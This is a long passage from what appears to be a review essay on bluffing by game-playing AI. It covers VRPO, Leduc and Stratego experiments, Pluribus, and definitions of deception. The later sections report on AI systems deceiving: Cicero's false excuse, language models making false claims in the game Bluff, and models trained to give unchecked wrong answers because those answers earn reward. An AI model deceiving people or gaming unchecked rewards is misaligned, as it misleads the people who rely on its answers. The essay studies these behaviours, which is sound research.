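The sum is the average value of the next situation under the policy of whoever acts there. This rule is called Expected SARSA. The advantage estimate starts with the critic's value for the chosen action minus its average over all actions, then adds the errors, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ at each step. With these added errors, the method is called Expected SARSA(λ). If the critic is perfect, every error is zero. The estimated advantage of heads in matching pennies is then zero whatever the second player does, and the bluff's estimated advantage in the Kuhn example is always its true value, 2/3.

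Fan and Farina prove that even an imperfect critic, if sufficiently accurate, gives a smaller average squared error than the ordinary method does with a perfect critic, as long as there is some noise to remove. In matching pennies, the critic is accurate enough if all its values are within a quarter of a point of the true ones. With λ at 1, the update also points in the right direction on average, however inaccurate the critic is. Their full algorithm, variance-reduced policy optimisation (VRPO), works much like PPO with a penalty for distance from uniform play, apart from how it estimates advantages and trains the critic.

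### A critic that sees every card

This works only if the critic receives the hidden information. In matching pennies, a critic given only the second player's information would value heads and tails equally, because its input would not include the first player's choice. The final result would still differ from its estimate by one point in either direction, so the noise would remain. Fan and Farina therefore give the critic both players' cards during training.

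The critic sees both players' cards during training, but it does not teach the player to bluff only when the opponent can fold, because the policy network never receives the opponent's cards. The critic plays no part after training. When the second player in Kuhn poker has a jack and both players use equilibrium rates, the critic's estimate for a bet is one chip lower than for a check if the opponent has a king, and one chip higher if the opponent has a queen. The policy cannot tell these cases apart, so it has to bet with the same probability in both. Over many deals the two corrections cancel out, and the bluffing rate does not change.

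The Hearts player that learned with all four hands visible used its full-information estimates to choose its cards, whereas VRPO's critic only evaluates the choices of a player who sees less. VRPO averages over community cards that have not yet appeared by treating the deck as another player that follows a fixed policy. Some noise from the deal remains, as the opposite corrections for the king and queen show.

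Fan and Farina tested VRPO in three of the games from Rudolph and colleagues' study. It had more than 15% lower exploitability than PPO, PPG, MMD and MAPPO, a version of PPO whose critic also sees all the hidden information. These are averages from one set of runs with λ at 0.95:

| Game | VRPO | MAPPO | Best of PPO, PPG and MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex with hidden moves | 0.079 | 0.125 | 0.124 |
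| Tic-tac-toe with hidden moves | 0.090 | 0.117 | 0.120 |
| Liar's dice | 0.092 | 0.117 | 0.111 |

The comparison with MAPPO is the most informative because both critics receive all the information in the game. When Fan and Farina set λ to zero, which removes later actions from the ordinary estimate, MAPPO's exploitability fell to between 0.104 and 0.106 in all three games. PPO did worse with λ at zero in each game, probably because its critic receives less information and makes poorer predictions. These results fit the explanation that later actions add noise to the estimate, and that a player needs a good critic to leave them out.

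The size of VRPO's improvement depends on the strength of the penalty for distance from uniform play, which Fan and Farina varied in another experiment. When each method used its best penalty strength, VRPO's exploitability was 0.086 in Hex, compared with 0.095 for the nearest competitor, and 0.089 compared with 0.103 in tic-tac-toe. In liar's dice the scores were 0.099 and 0.102, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the weakest penalty they tried, VRPO was the most exploitable method in all three games, so reducing the noise does not replace regularisation.

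### Dou Dizhu and no-limit hold'em

For Dou Dizhu, Fan and Farina broke complicated plays into a series of smaller choices. To play a straight, for example, the program first chooses the type of combination and its lowest card, then the highest card. This reduced the maximum number of options at each step from 27,472 to 35, few enough for the program to average over all of them. VRPO trained for about 55 hours on four graphics processors.

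VRPO then played 100,000 deals against PerfectDou, the strongest previous program, and repeated each deal with the sides swapped. It won by an average of 0.152 points per game (standard error 0.004). It also beat DouZero by 0.286 points per game. A peasant normally wins or loses one point and the landlord two, and certain combinations double the stakes. VRPO had overtaken PerfectDou after about 40% as much training, even though PerfectDou was trained with extra hand-designed rewards and VRPO received only the final score.

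This is a clear improvement in playing strength, but VRPO always chose its most probable action in these matches, so its wins do not show that randomising during play helped. Learning a mixed policy may still have helped it find good plays during training.

Fan and Farina also trained VRPO for about 63 hours on two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. They tested it against Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, held in 2018. Over a million hands, VRPO won 33 ± 19 mbb/hand. It did not search ahead during play, and it chose its own bet sizes instead of picking from a short list.

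Fan and Farina say that this is not a decisive win. They do not define the ±19, but a comparison with another match suggests that it is one standard error. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) report that their program beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/hand over 150,000 hands. If results varied as much from hand to hand in both matches, an uncertainty of 41 would shrink to about 16 over a million hands, close to Fan and Farina's figure. If the ±19 is one standard error, a 95% confidence interval for VRPO's result runs from about −4 to +70 mbb/hand, and the two programs could be equally strong.

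Even a draw with Slumbot is a considerable achievement for a network that learned by self-play in less than three days. The result has some independent support. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) trained a different policy-gradient agent, which uses a moving reference policy and treats bet size as continuous. After four days of training, and also without search, it won 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/hand against Slumbot over 900,000 hands. Together, the two studies make it very likely that regularised policy gradients can reach about Slumbot's level in the full game.

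However, Slumbot is no longer a leading program. It lost heavily to GTO Wizard AI, and *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that even language models following detailed written poker rules lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did.

Drawing with Slumbot is also weak evidence about a program's exploitability. *DeepStack* (2017) points out that two poker strategies can tie against each other yet differ enormously in how much a worst-case opponent could win from them. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) introduced a method that finds weaknesses by looking a short distance ahead for a good reply to a program's complete policy. Schmid reports that it won as much as 4,020 mbb/hand from the 2016 version of Slumbot, more than five times what a player loses by always folding. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021)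 found large weaknesses in a newer version too. A program could therefore draw with Slumbot despite having equally serious weaknesses, because Slumbot does not look for them.

Provost and colleagues add that an equilibrium opponent that never adapts does not punish a player for taking reasonable actions at the wrong frequency, such as bluffing with every jack in Kuhn poker. Slumbot does not play an exact equilibrium, but its policy is also fixed, so it cannot learn to call more often against a player who bluffs too much.

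VRPO's settings in the Slumbot match also removed most of its mixing. Fan and Farina sampled its actions at a temperature of 0.1 to get rid of poor ones that the penalty had kept in its strategy, such as going all-in at the start of a hand. This temperature raises each probability to the tenth power and then rescales the results to add up to one. An agent that had learned to bluff 40% of the time and check 60% of the time in a given situation would bluff there less than 2% of the time during the match.

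## Bluffing measured in trained agents

To measure how often an agent bluffs, a researcher has to record its cards and actions over many hands and decide which bets count as bluffs, because match results such as VRPO's do not show this. The total depends on which hands the researcher calls weak, who the opponent is, and whether every fold counts as a success.

### What a count of bluffs depends on

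Kuhn poker shows how much these choices matter. Suppose the first player always checks, then calls any bet with a king. In 900 hands, the second player gets about 300 jacks. The results depend on both players' policies:

| How often the second player bets a jack | How often the first player calls with a queen | Bluffs in 900 hands | Bluffs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 100 | 33% |
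| Always | 1/3 | 300 | 33% |
| 1/3 | Never | 100 | 50% |
| 1/3 | Always | 100 | 0% |

The success rate of bluffs depends entirely on how often the first player folds. If the first player's policy stays the same, an opponent who bluffs with every jack has the same success rate as one who bluffs at the equilibrium rate. The success rate therefore cannot show whether a player bluffs too much.

Weak hands are easy to identify in Kuhn poker, but not in larger games. In *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games*, Guazzini and Vilone looked for bluffs without defining a weak hand. Each of their four simulated players learned a probability of raising for every combination of hand value and pot size. Guazzini and Vilone expected the probability of raising with a middling hand to fall steadily as the pot grew, and they interpreted irregularities as signs of bluffing. They found irregularities in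 all four players. However, chance during training would also produce irregularities, and raising with a middling hand can be correct even if nobody folds.

### DQN against CFR in Leduc hold'em

Začiragić and colleagues counted bluffs directly in a version of Leduc hold'em played with a full 52-card deck. Each of the two players gets one card. They bet, see one shared card and bet again. A card that pairs the shared card beats any unpaired card, and suits break ties. One player starts by putting in one chip and the other puts in two. Raises are two chips in the first round and four in the second, and each player can raise at most twice per round.

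A DQN agent and an agent using a custom version of CFR trained against each other for 100,000 games. Before each game, the CFR agent went through the game tree ten times, treating DQN's current policy as fixed. After each game, DQN updated its network. DQN won more than 55% of games early on, but mostly between 46% and 49% later. The researchers then saved both agents and logged another 100,000 games between them.

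The CFR agent may not have played an equilibrium strategy, because it trained against DQN instead of itself. Začiragić and colleagues also acknowledge that the training was too short to guarantee one. The experiment therefore compares two learners that had adapted to each other.

The researchers used two rules to identify bluffs. The first counted any raise with an unpaired card below a ten. The second approximated their formal definition of a bluff. It counted a raise if the hand was at least half a standard deviation below the average of the other hands that had led to a raise in the same kind of situation, and if raising was more profitable than checking or calling. The researchers compared pairs only with other pairs. If more than 70% of the raises in a situation came from pairs, any unpaired hand counted as weak enough. Under both rules, a bluff succeeded if the opponent folded immediately.

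| Measure | CFR | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bluffs, both rules | More | Fewer |
| Success rate, card rule | 36% | 34% |
| Success rate, statistical rule | 37% | 39% |
| Most frequent bluffing cards, card rule | 7 to 9 | 3 to 6 |
| Most frequent bluffing cards, statistical rule | 5 to 7 | 5 and 6 |

Začiragić and colleagues suggest that CFR bluffed more than DQN because CFR must stay unpredictable, whereas DQN bluffs only when it estimates that bluffing is profitable. They conclude from the similar success rates that bluffing is an essential part of the game, not of the algorithm.

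### The four tests

Many of the hands that the researchers counted as bluffs were not weak. The eight is the middle of the deck's 13 ranks, so a nine is better than average. Against a random card, a nine wins about 57% of showdowns, compared with 9% for a two. Raising with a nine in the first round may be a good bet rather than a bluff, especially since both agents rarely folded in that round. This problem mainly affects the CFR agent, whose bluffs under the card rule were most often made with sevens, eights and nines.

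A different problem with the statistical rule is that it can count a pair as a bluff if the pair is weaker than most other pairs. A player who has paired the shared card can lose only to the two remaining cards of that rank, so even the weakest pair wins at least 96% of the time against a random card.

The second test is whether the raises caused folds. They almost certainly did, since a player who isn't facing a bet has no reason to fold. But the researchers counted every fold, including folds of hands that were already losing. Both cards are known in a simulation, so they could have counted those folds separately.

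The success rates do not show whether the agents' preference for raising depended on folds, or even whether the bluffs made money. A bet in the second round costs four chips. If neither player raised in the first round, the pot contains four chips, and a bluff that cannot win after a call has to succeed half the time to break even. After one raise and a call in the first round, the pot contains eight chips, and the bluff has to succeed only a third of the time. After two raises, a quarter is enough. A 36% success rate could therefore be profitable or not, depending on the pots in which the agent bluffed. Some first-round raises may also have been semi-bluffs that won when the shared card made a pair. The researchers could have separated these possibilities by retraining each agent against an opponent that never folded.

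The evidence is better on the fourth test, because the agents kept raising with low cards for 100,000 games after training ended. However, the results come from one saved copy of each agent, and the agents' win rates were still fluctuating when training stopped. Copies saved earlier or later might have bluffed much more or less.

### The game or the algorithm?

Two very different algorithms, CFR and DQN, both learned to raise with low cards, which is some evidence that the game rewards doing so. Their similar success rates add little to this evidence, because each agent's success rate is the rate at which the other folded. The rates therefore show that the two agents folded about equally often. Začiragić and colleagues recognise that success depends on the opponent's willingness to fold, but take the similar rates as a sign that the agents were about equally skilled. A fairer comparison would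 test both agents against the same third opponent.

An overall success rate also combines two different rounds. Both agents usually called in the first round, but folded more often than they called or raised after seeing the shared card. If a bluff succeeds 10% of the time in the first round and 60% in the second, an agent that bluffs equally often in both will have an overall success rate of 35%, while one that makes four-fifths of its bluffs in the first round will have a rate of 20%. Two agents with the same overall rate could likewise play very differently.

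An earlier version of the experiment had very different results. Začiragić (2025), in *Bluffing tendencies in Leduc Hold’em*, a bachelor's thesis, used the ordinary six-card deck and counted any raise with an unpaired jack or queen:

| | Six-card experiment | 52-card experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Agent that bluffed more | DQN | CFR |
| Success rates of the two agents | About a third and a tenth | 36% and 34% |

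It is unclear which agent's bluffs had the higher success rate in the six-card experiment. The thesis attributes the higher rate to CFR, but its counts are inconsistent. DQN made about 44,000 bluffs, and CFR had to fold, call or raise in response to each. Yet the responses listed for CFR total only about 19,000, while those listed for DQN total more than 40,000, even though DQN supposedly faced fewer bluffs. The labels may be swapped. In either case, one agent's bluffs succeeded about three times as often as the other's.

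Many of these raises were probably not bluffs. About two-thirds came before the shared card appeared, and Začiragić recorded no folds in that round. These raises therefore made no money through immediate folds, though they could have set up a later bluff by making the pot larger. Queens accounted for about 60% of the raises that the thesis counted as DQN's bluffs and for the vast majority of CFR's. Before the shared card appears, however, a queen is an average card, winning and losing equally often against a random opponent.

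The two experiments used different decks, training lengths and definitions of a bluff, so we cannot tell which difference reversed the result. But the reversal is a good reason to doubt that the game alone determines how often agents bluff or how often their bluffs succeed.

### Comparing agents with an equilibrium

Neither experiment shows whether the agents bluffed at a sensible rate. Ordinary CFR in self-play can compute a policy very close to equilibrium for six-card Leduc. The 52-card version is larger, but still tiny compared with the hold'em game that Cepheus essentially solved. A researcher could compare the trained agents directly with the equilibrium policy, which would give the probability of raising with each card after each sequence of bets.

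Začiragić and colleagues say that DQN "under-bluffs compared to CFR", but perhaps CFR bluffed too much. Comparing both agents with an equilibrium policy would show which was closer to equilibrium, and in which situations. It would also reduce the need for an arbitrary dividing line between weak and strong cards, because the researcher could make the comparison separately for each card.

A game may have several equilibria with different bluffing rates, as Kuhn poker does for the first player. The share of bets that are bluffs may then be a better standard, because in Kuhn poker it is the same in every equilibrium where the first player sometimes opens with a bet. Researchers could also calculate the agent's exploitability, which does not depend on choosing one equilibrium.

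Bluffing more often than at equilibrium can be correct if the opponent folds too much. The researcher should therefore also calculate the best response to the saved opponent. If DQN's bluffs matched that best response but differed from equilibrium, DQN would have learned to exploit CFR's weaknesses. If they matched neither, errors in DQN's value estimates would be a more likely explanation.

### BluffJAX

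Measurements like these require many training runs, which are becoming much faster. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026) introduced software that plays thousands of matches at once on a graphics processor. With 10,000 matches running in parallel, even the slowest of its ten games processes about 20 million actions per second.

Nine of the ten games use cards: Kuhn poker, Leduc, two forms of Texas hold'em, five-card draw, seven-card stud, Goofspiel, Bluff and Kemps. The tenth is Werewolf, in which players have secret roles. Reddi and colleagues tested PPO and PQN, a form of Q-learning designed for many parallel games. They also built a version of NFSP on each. They trained every algorithm on 10 million samples of self-play and repeated each experiment with 10 random seeds.

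In Kuhn poker, PPO and PQN became much less exploitable than random play, but their exploitability tended to rise and fall during training. The NFSP versions did better in both Kuhn and Leduc, although they remained far from equilibrium in Leduc. The swings in exploitability fit the cycles described earlier, and with ten seeds, they are unlikely to have come from one unlucky run. They are another reason not to judge an agent's bluffing from a single saved copy.

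The game of Bluff, also called Cheat, seems ideal for studying deception. Players take turns discarding cards face down and saying what the cards are. They can lie, and the other players can challenge the claim. The first player to get rid of all their cards wins. In Kemps, teams of two try to collect four cards of the same rank and signal this to each other without the other teams noticing.

Reddi and colleagues tested the NFSP agents in these games against a PPO-based NFSP agent with half as much training. Neither version broke even in Bluff or Kemps, although both did well in five-card draw, seven-card stud and Werewolf. The researchers attribute the low win rates to draws in games that reached the time limit. They also suggest that Bluff is particularly hard because an agent has to predict when its opponents are lying.

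The low win rates could mean that the agents lacked an important skill, recognising lies, or that they lied and challenged quite well but hit time limits before finishing their games. Reddi and colleagues report exploitability, winnings and win rates, but not how often agents lied or challenged, so their results do not show whether the agents learned to bluff.

False claims in Bluff would be easier to count than bluffs in poker, because the program knows which cards each player discarded and the researcher would not have to define a weak hand. To calculate a lying rate, the researcher would need to exclude cases where a player had no suitable card and had to lie. Comparing how often opponents challenged true and false claims would show whether they could tell the difference.

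### DeepNash and Ataraxos in Stratego

Evidence from stronger programs consists mainly of selected examples. Perolat and colleagues describe three bluffs from DeepNash's Stratego matches on Gravon. Stratego players can see where an opponent's pieces are, but usually learn what a piece is only when it fights. A higher-numbered piece normally captures a lower one, but the Spy can capture a 10 by attacking it.

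In the first example, DeepNash chased an opponent's 8 with an unidentified Scout, which is a 2. The opponent apparently thought the Scout was the 10 and tried to capture it with the Spy, but lost the Spy. In the second, DeepNash moved its real 10 as though it were a weaker piece, and the opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8. In the third, DeepNash moved a Scout close to the opponent's 10, where it looked like a Spy. This helped DeepNash capture a 5 a few moves later.

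The first example is closest to a poker bluff, because the Scout would have lost a fight with the 8. The second is more like slow-playing. Guazzini and Vilone point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern used the word "bluffing" for both, since a player may want to appear strong when weak or weak when strong. Perolat and colleagues say they use terms such as "bluffing" for convenience, to describe the play as a human observer might.

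These examples show that DeepNash could mislead people, but not how often it did so. If it chased an 8 with a Scout in one game out of 50, the move might have been a rare accident that worked. If it chased 8s with both Scouts and 10s in suitable proportions, opponents could not have known when to retreat. The single Lerpa hand that Hurwitz and Marwala described also does not show how often their agent bluffed.

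The quality of the opponents matters too. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that DeepNash's opponents on Gravon were far below the top level. These opponents also did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for patterns in its bluffs. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that the code no longer works, so researchers can no longer test its bluffs.

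Sokota and colleagues built a much stronger Stratego program called Ataraxos. It learned by self-play with regularised policy gradients, and during games it searched ahead by sampling possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to find the program's weaknesses and knew that it would not adapt to him, so he would have had a good chance to exploit any obvious pattern in its bluffing.

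Players who studied Ataraxos thought it used some bluffs less often than people do but made others that people consider much too risky. Their comparison of frequencies is more informative than a single example, but it is still an impression, and they may have remembered the most surprising moves best.

Ataraxos would be a good program in which to count bluffs properly, because its code and the records of the Niemeijer games are public and training it cost less than $8,000. The program already tracks "threats", in which a piece moves next to an opposing piece, and "evasions", in which the threatened piece moves away. A researcher could count how often a hidden piece threatens a known piece that would beat it, as a proportion of the opportunities to do so. An evasion would then resemble a fold in poker. Comparing these threats with threats by strong hidden pieces would show whether opponents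 could safely ignore such moves.

A researcher could also use the search to run a rough version of the third test without retraining. Ataraxos evaluates a move by simulating how the game might continue. The researcher could make the simulated opponent always attack a hidden piece that threatens it, then check whether Ataraxos still prefers to threaten with weak pieces. This would not completely remove the effect of evasions, because the networks that guide the search learned from games in which opponents sometimes retreated.

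### Pluribus in six-player poker

Pluribus learned by regret minimisation, without human examples, and searched ahead during play. It shows that this approach can produce bluffing, but its bluffs are not evidence about temporal-difference learning. Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown developed the program at Carnegie Mellon University with Facebook. The university published a video in which Pluribus "makes a massive bluff" against professionals and wins.

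The video is another selected example. It shows that Pluribus could win a large pot with a bluff, but an agent that bluffed far too often would also win some large pots that way. Winnings are also a poor substitute for a count of bluffs. Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* reports that Pluribus won about $480 per 100 hands over 10,000 hands. That figure includes a correction for luck, and *Playing the Player* (2025) points out that the uncorrected result was a net loss. If luck can affect a whole match this much, the results of a few bluffs are weak evidence of whether they were good decisions.

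For Pluribus, however, researchers can study more than selected examples, because its hands are public. *Rational AI* (2021) describes a set of 67 games averaging 149 hands each, or about 10,000 hands. Pluribus also avoids one of the problems with the Leduc agents. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that it does not adapt to its opponents' habits, so its bluffing rate in a given situation should not change during the match.

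The main difficulty would be sample size. Suppose Pluribus reached the last round of betting 200 times with a hand that could not win a showdown, and bluffed 30% of the time. The standard error would be about three percentage points, small enough to distinguish this rate from 10%. But the right bluffing rate depends on the size of the bet, the number of opponents and the earlier betting, and dividing 200 hands among these situations would leave only a few in each.

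## Whether a learned bluff is deception

Whether a bluff counts as deception depends on what deception requires, and researchers disagree about that. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, include the poker program Pluribus in their survey of AI systems that have learned to deceive. In their definition, a system deceives when it regularly causes others to hold false beliefs, as a way of achieving something other than telling the truth. Their verdict on Pluribus rests on five premises:

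1. Pluribus made a large bet without the best hand, and its opponents folded.
2. A bet of that size usually indicates a strong hand, so it gave the opponents a false belief.
3. The bet belonged to a regular pattern of behaviour and was not an accident.
4. The pattern served an outcome other than truth, namely winning.
5. A system can deceive without having beliefs, goals or an intention to mislead.

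The only evidence they give of a regular pattern is the video of a single hand. Better evidence comes from the developers' description of Pluribus, which works out what it would do with every hand it could hold before it chooses an action for the hand it has, according to Facebook AI (2019). Betting with some weak hands is therefore a regular part of its policy.

Park and colleagues leave intent out of their definition because it is hard to say whether an AI system has beliefs or desires, and the false beliefs it causes can do harm either way. A later survey with the same short title, *AI Deception* (2025), also defines deception by its effects. A signal is deceptive if it leads someone to form a false belief and act on it in a way that benefits the system.

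### Opponents who expect bluffs

Poker players know that their opponents may bluff. This is a good reason not to blame a bluffer, but it doesn't refute any of the five premises, because people can agree to be deceived, as a magician's audience does. *The Moral Poker Face* treats bluffing as a type of deception that is permissible in poker, where players know it is part of the game, whereas people in everyday situations lack that knowledge.

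A more serious objection is that bluffs need not cause false beliefs. At equilibrium, a player can announce their bluffing rate without losing anything. In Kuhn poker, an opponent who holds a queen and knows the equilibrium policy will correctly put the chance that a bet comes from a jack at one in four. The opponent may still fold, because calling and folding have the same expected value at those odds. So a fold does not show that the opponent believed something false.

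The definition of deception in *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) answers this objection. An action is deceptive if it leads the other player to beliefs further from the truth than another available action would have. Suppose the first player has checked with a queen and the second player holds a jack. If the second player checks, the first player knows the card is a jack, because a king would have bet. If the second player bets, the first player thinks a jack is 25% likely. The bluff is therefore deceptive by Sobel's definition, even though the first player's odds are right on average.

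The same bluff does not deceive a first player who holds the king. The second player never bets a queen after a check, so the bet reveals that the second player holds the jack.

Biologists' examples raise the same problem. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* discusses a predator that copies the mating flashes of its prey. Once the prey have adapted to how often a flash comes from a predator, the flashes no longer mislead them on average. According to the essay, the philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis accept that the predator's flash is then not deceptive, although they agree it seems deceptive.

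Outside equilibrium, the objection is much weaker. Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker bets every jack, but a first player holding a queen expects bets on only a third of them. After a bet, the first player will put the chance of a jack at 25% when it is really 50%, so the belief is wrong even on average. A greedy learner that swings between always and never bluffing could easily cause such errors. Pluribus is also not guaranteed to play an equilibrium in a six-player game, and the professionals it beat did not know its policy. Ettinger and Jehiel model this kind of ignorance in *A Theory of Deception*. Their players know only roughly how an opponent behaves, which makes possible a deceptive bargaining tactic that would be hard to explain between fully rational players.

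### Bluffing without a model of beliefs

Other critics accept that a bluff can cause a false belief but deny that this is enough to make it deception. Sobel himself assumes that a deceiver has a model of how the other player will interpret an action. The Lerpa network had no such model, and its estimates could reflect opponents' folds without reflecting why they folded. Such a network would learn to bet weak hands even against opponents who folded at random, regardless of what they believed. Those bets could pass all four tests for a learned bluff, so the tests identify bluffs but do not show that they deceived anyone.

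Pluribus is a harder case because it has something close to a model of what a well-informed opponent should believe, though not of what any actual opponent believes. To keep its play balanced, it calculates how likely it would have been to reach the current situation with each possible hand. An opponent who knew its policy would use the same probabilities to infer its cards. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* distinguishes deception that an agent learns by trial and error from deception that targets another agent's reasoning, but uses the word for both.

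Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that Park and colleagues' definition is useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a system acts as it does. He imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and then denies having done so. This looks like deceit, but the system denies the trade because of a coin flip, not because the denial misleads anyone.

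Shkolnikov wants evidence that an agent made its choice partly because misleading someone was advantageous. He considers poker bluffing a useful baseline because misrepresenting a hand can raise a player's expected winnings. Retraining an agent against opponents who cannot fold would provide part of this evidence, but it would not show whether opponents in the original training folded because they held false beliefs.

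Park and colleagues can reply that their definition deliberately leaves these questions open. They also point to theories under which a system has beliefs and goals if we need them to explain its behaviour. That argument may justify attributing beliefs and goals to a language model, but it gives little reason to attribute them to a small card-playing network, because the estimated value of each action already explains what the network does.

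A self-play agent's bluffs are deceptive under a functional definition if they regularly mislead the opponents it faces. Researchers could measure this by asking human opponents, before they call or fold, how likely they think it is that the agent has a weak hand. If deception requires intent, neither the agent's bluffs nor its opponents' folds are enough to establish it.

### Bets and false statements

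Even if a bluff is deceptive, it is not a lie under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). That definition requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants another person to believe. A bet with a jack is not a statement. An unmarried person who wears a wedding ring may likewise deceive people without making a statement.

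In the card game Bluff, by contrast, a player who discards a five face down and calls it a nine says something false. For Sobel, this is a lie whether or not anyone is likely to believe it, because the words have an accepted meaning and the player knows they are untrue. But as in poker, everyone knows the rules, and an opponent who doubts the claim can challenge it.

Some of Park and colleagues' other examples go beyond what players agree to. Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. In one game, Cicero planned with Germany to attack England, then promised to protect England. Diplomacy players have reason to expect this kind of betrayal. But after a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend, a false statement about the world outside the game that the rules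 of Diplomacy don't call for.

### Language models playing Bluff

Self-play agents have had little success at Bluff so far, but language models can play it without special training. In *The Point of No Return* (May 2026), Merrill and Srivastava studied when four language models become likely to lie as they write out their reasoning. Bluff was one of five settings in which lying could be useful, and the instructions never told the models to lie. A player could put down any number of cards, including none, so a model without the right card did not have to make a false claim. The researchers' software counted a move as deceptive if at least one card did not match the announced rank.

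Merrill and Srivastava sampled several answers to the same position and kept one honest and one deceptive. They then cut off the model's reasoning after a chosen sentence, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how many continuations ended in a false claim. They repeated this at different sentences to see where lying became more likely. They treated a sentence as a point of commitment to deception if it raised the rate of false claims by more than 30 percentage points, and to honesty if it lowered the rate by that much.

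These are the results for Bluff:

| Model | Deceptive answers with a sudden rise | Average position of the first rise in the reasoning | Honest answers with a sudden fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 38.6% | 73% of the way through | 12.7% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 44.4% | 67% | 18.5% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 63% | 10.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.1% | 55% | 49.0% |

When a sudden rise occurred, it usually came in the second half of the reasoning. But most deceptive answers from every model had no sudden rise. In those cases, a false claim may have been likely from the start or become likely gradually. The study does not show how often the models lie in Bluff, because the researchers deliberately collected about 2,500 honest and 2,500 deceptive answers from each model.

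Repeated sampling addresses one of Shkolnikov's concerns, that a single false answer may be an unlikely accident, but it does not show why a model made the false claim. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that their labels do not track intent, and a model that misread its cards would receive the same label as one that planned to lie. Replaying the positions against an opponent known to challenge every claim would help separate these cases, because planned lies should become much rarer while mistakes should continue.

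### Bluffing a reward program

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses "bluff" for a wrong answer that earns a reward because nothing checks it. Suppose a language model has to decide whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input that makes the program fail, which a test can confirm. If it answers "correct", no test can prove that answer right, so the model receives the reward without a check. By this definition, calling a buggy program correct is a bluff even if the model failed to find the bug.

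Let b be the reward for the unchecked answer, r the reward for a confirmed bug, and p the probability that an attempt to show a bug succeeds. An attempt earns pr on average, while a bluff always earns b. Bottman and Oblomkov trained their models with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to the same question and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. As a first approximation, training favours honest attempts when

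pr/b > 1.

If attempts succeed 77% of the time, a confirmed answer has to pay about 1.3 times as much as a bluff.

They tested this condition with small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) on logic problems, computer programs and school mathematics. In the mathematics task, the unchecked answer was "I don't know". Across seven combinations of model and task, every run with a ratio above 1 ended with honest answers to more than 20% of the problems where the model could bluff. Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also stayed honest, because practice raised the success rate. On one logic task with a starting ratio of 0.95, all four runs became much less honest, then recovered to between 68% and 85% honest answers. By then, the success rate had risen from 77% to about 86%, which lifted the ratio above 1.

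In a control experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, so better attempts earned nothing extra. All four runs at the same ratio collapsed into bluffing. This is good evidence that checking the answers, not just the size of the reward, made the recovery possible.

A more exact version of the condition is

p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted towards problems where the model still gives both answers, and κ measures the pull from correct programs. As a model learns to call those programs correct, it also becomes more likely to call buggy ones correct. This pull fades during training, so runs slightly above the threshold often became less honest before they recovered. Setting the reward for bugs too high caused the opposite problem. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs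 after 100 training steps, down from 80% and 74%.

The experiments include a close parallel to retraining a poker agent against opponents who never fold. Models trained on the logic tasks with no reward for unproved answers stayed at least 90% honest, so the bluffs depended on that reward.

Bottman and Oblomkov also looked for signs that the bluffing models still had the right answer. Before training, they fitted a simple classifier to tell true conclusions from false ones using one model's internal activity on a logic task. In ten copies that later collapsed into bluffing, the classifier still ranked a true conclusion above a false one 92% to 99% of the time. However, with its original cutoff, it now labelled 55% to 98% of the false conclusions as true. The ranking makes it unlikely that the models had merely lost the ability to tell true conclusions from false ones, but it does not show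 that they used this information to mislead anyone.

The training differs from poker because the reward program never adapts. Poker opponents can start calling a player who bluffs too often, but the reward for an unchecked answer stays the same however often the model gives it. Runs well below the threshold ended with at most 3% honest answers, much as a player in Kuhn poker should bluff with every jack against someone who folds every queen. The reward program also has no beliefs, so the model does not deceive it in Park and colleagues' sense, though it could mislead a person who later relied on its answers.

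### From games to other tasks

A network that can only fold, call or raise cannot make a false statement about anything outside the game. It makes more sense to worry about bluffing outside the game with language models, which use the same network to play games and to answer questions.

Merrill and Srivastava found some evidence that the same parts of a model support false claims in a game and misleading statements in other settings. They identified a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information between different parts of a text, that contributed to false claims in Bluff. When they replaced the activity of these heads with activity from honest answers, the probability of the sentence that committed the model to deception fell by 46% to 75% in Bluff and by 31% to 77% in the other four settings, which included selling a used car and advising an investor. Replacing the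 activity of randomly chosen heads usually had an effect of less than 15%. But the researchers did not train the models to play Bluff, so the result does not show that learning to bluff makes a model less honest.

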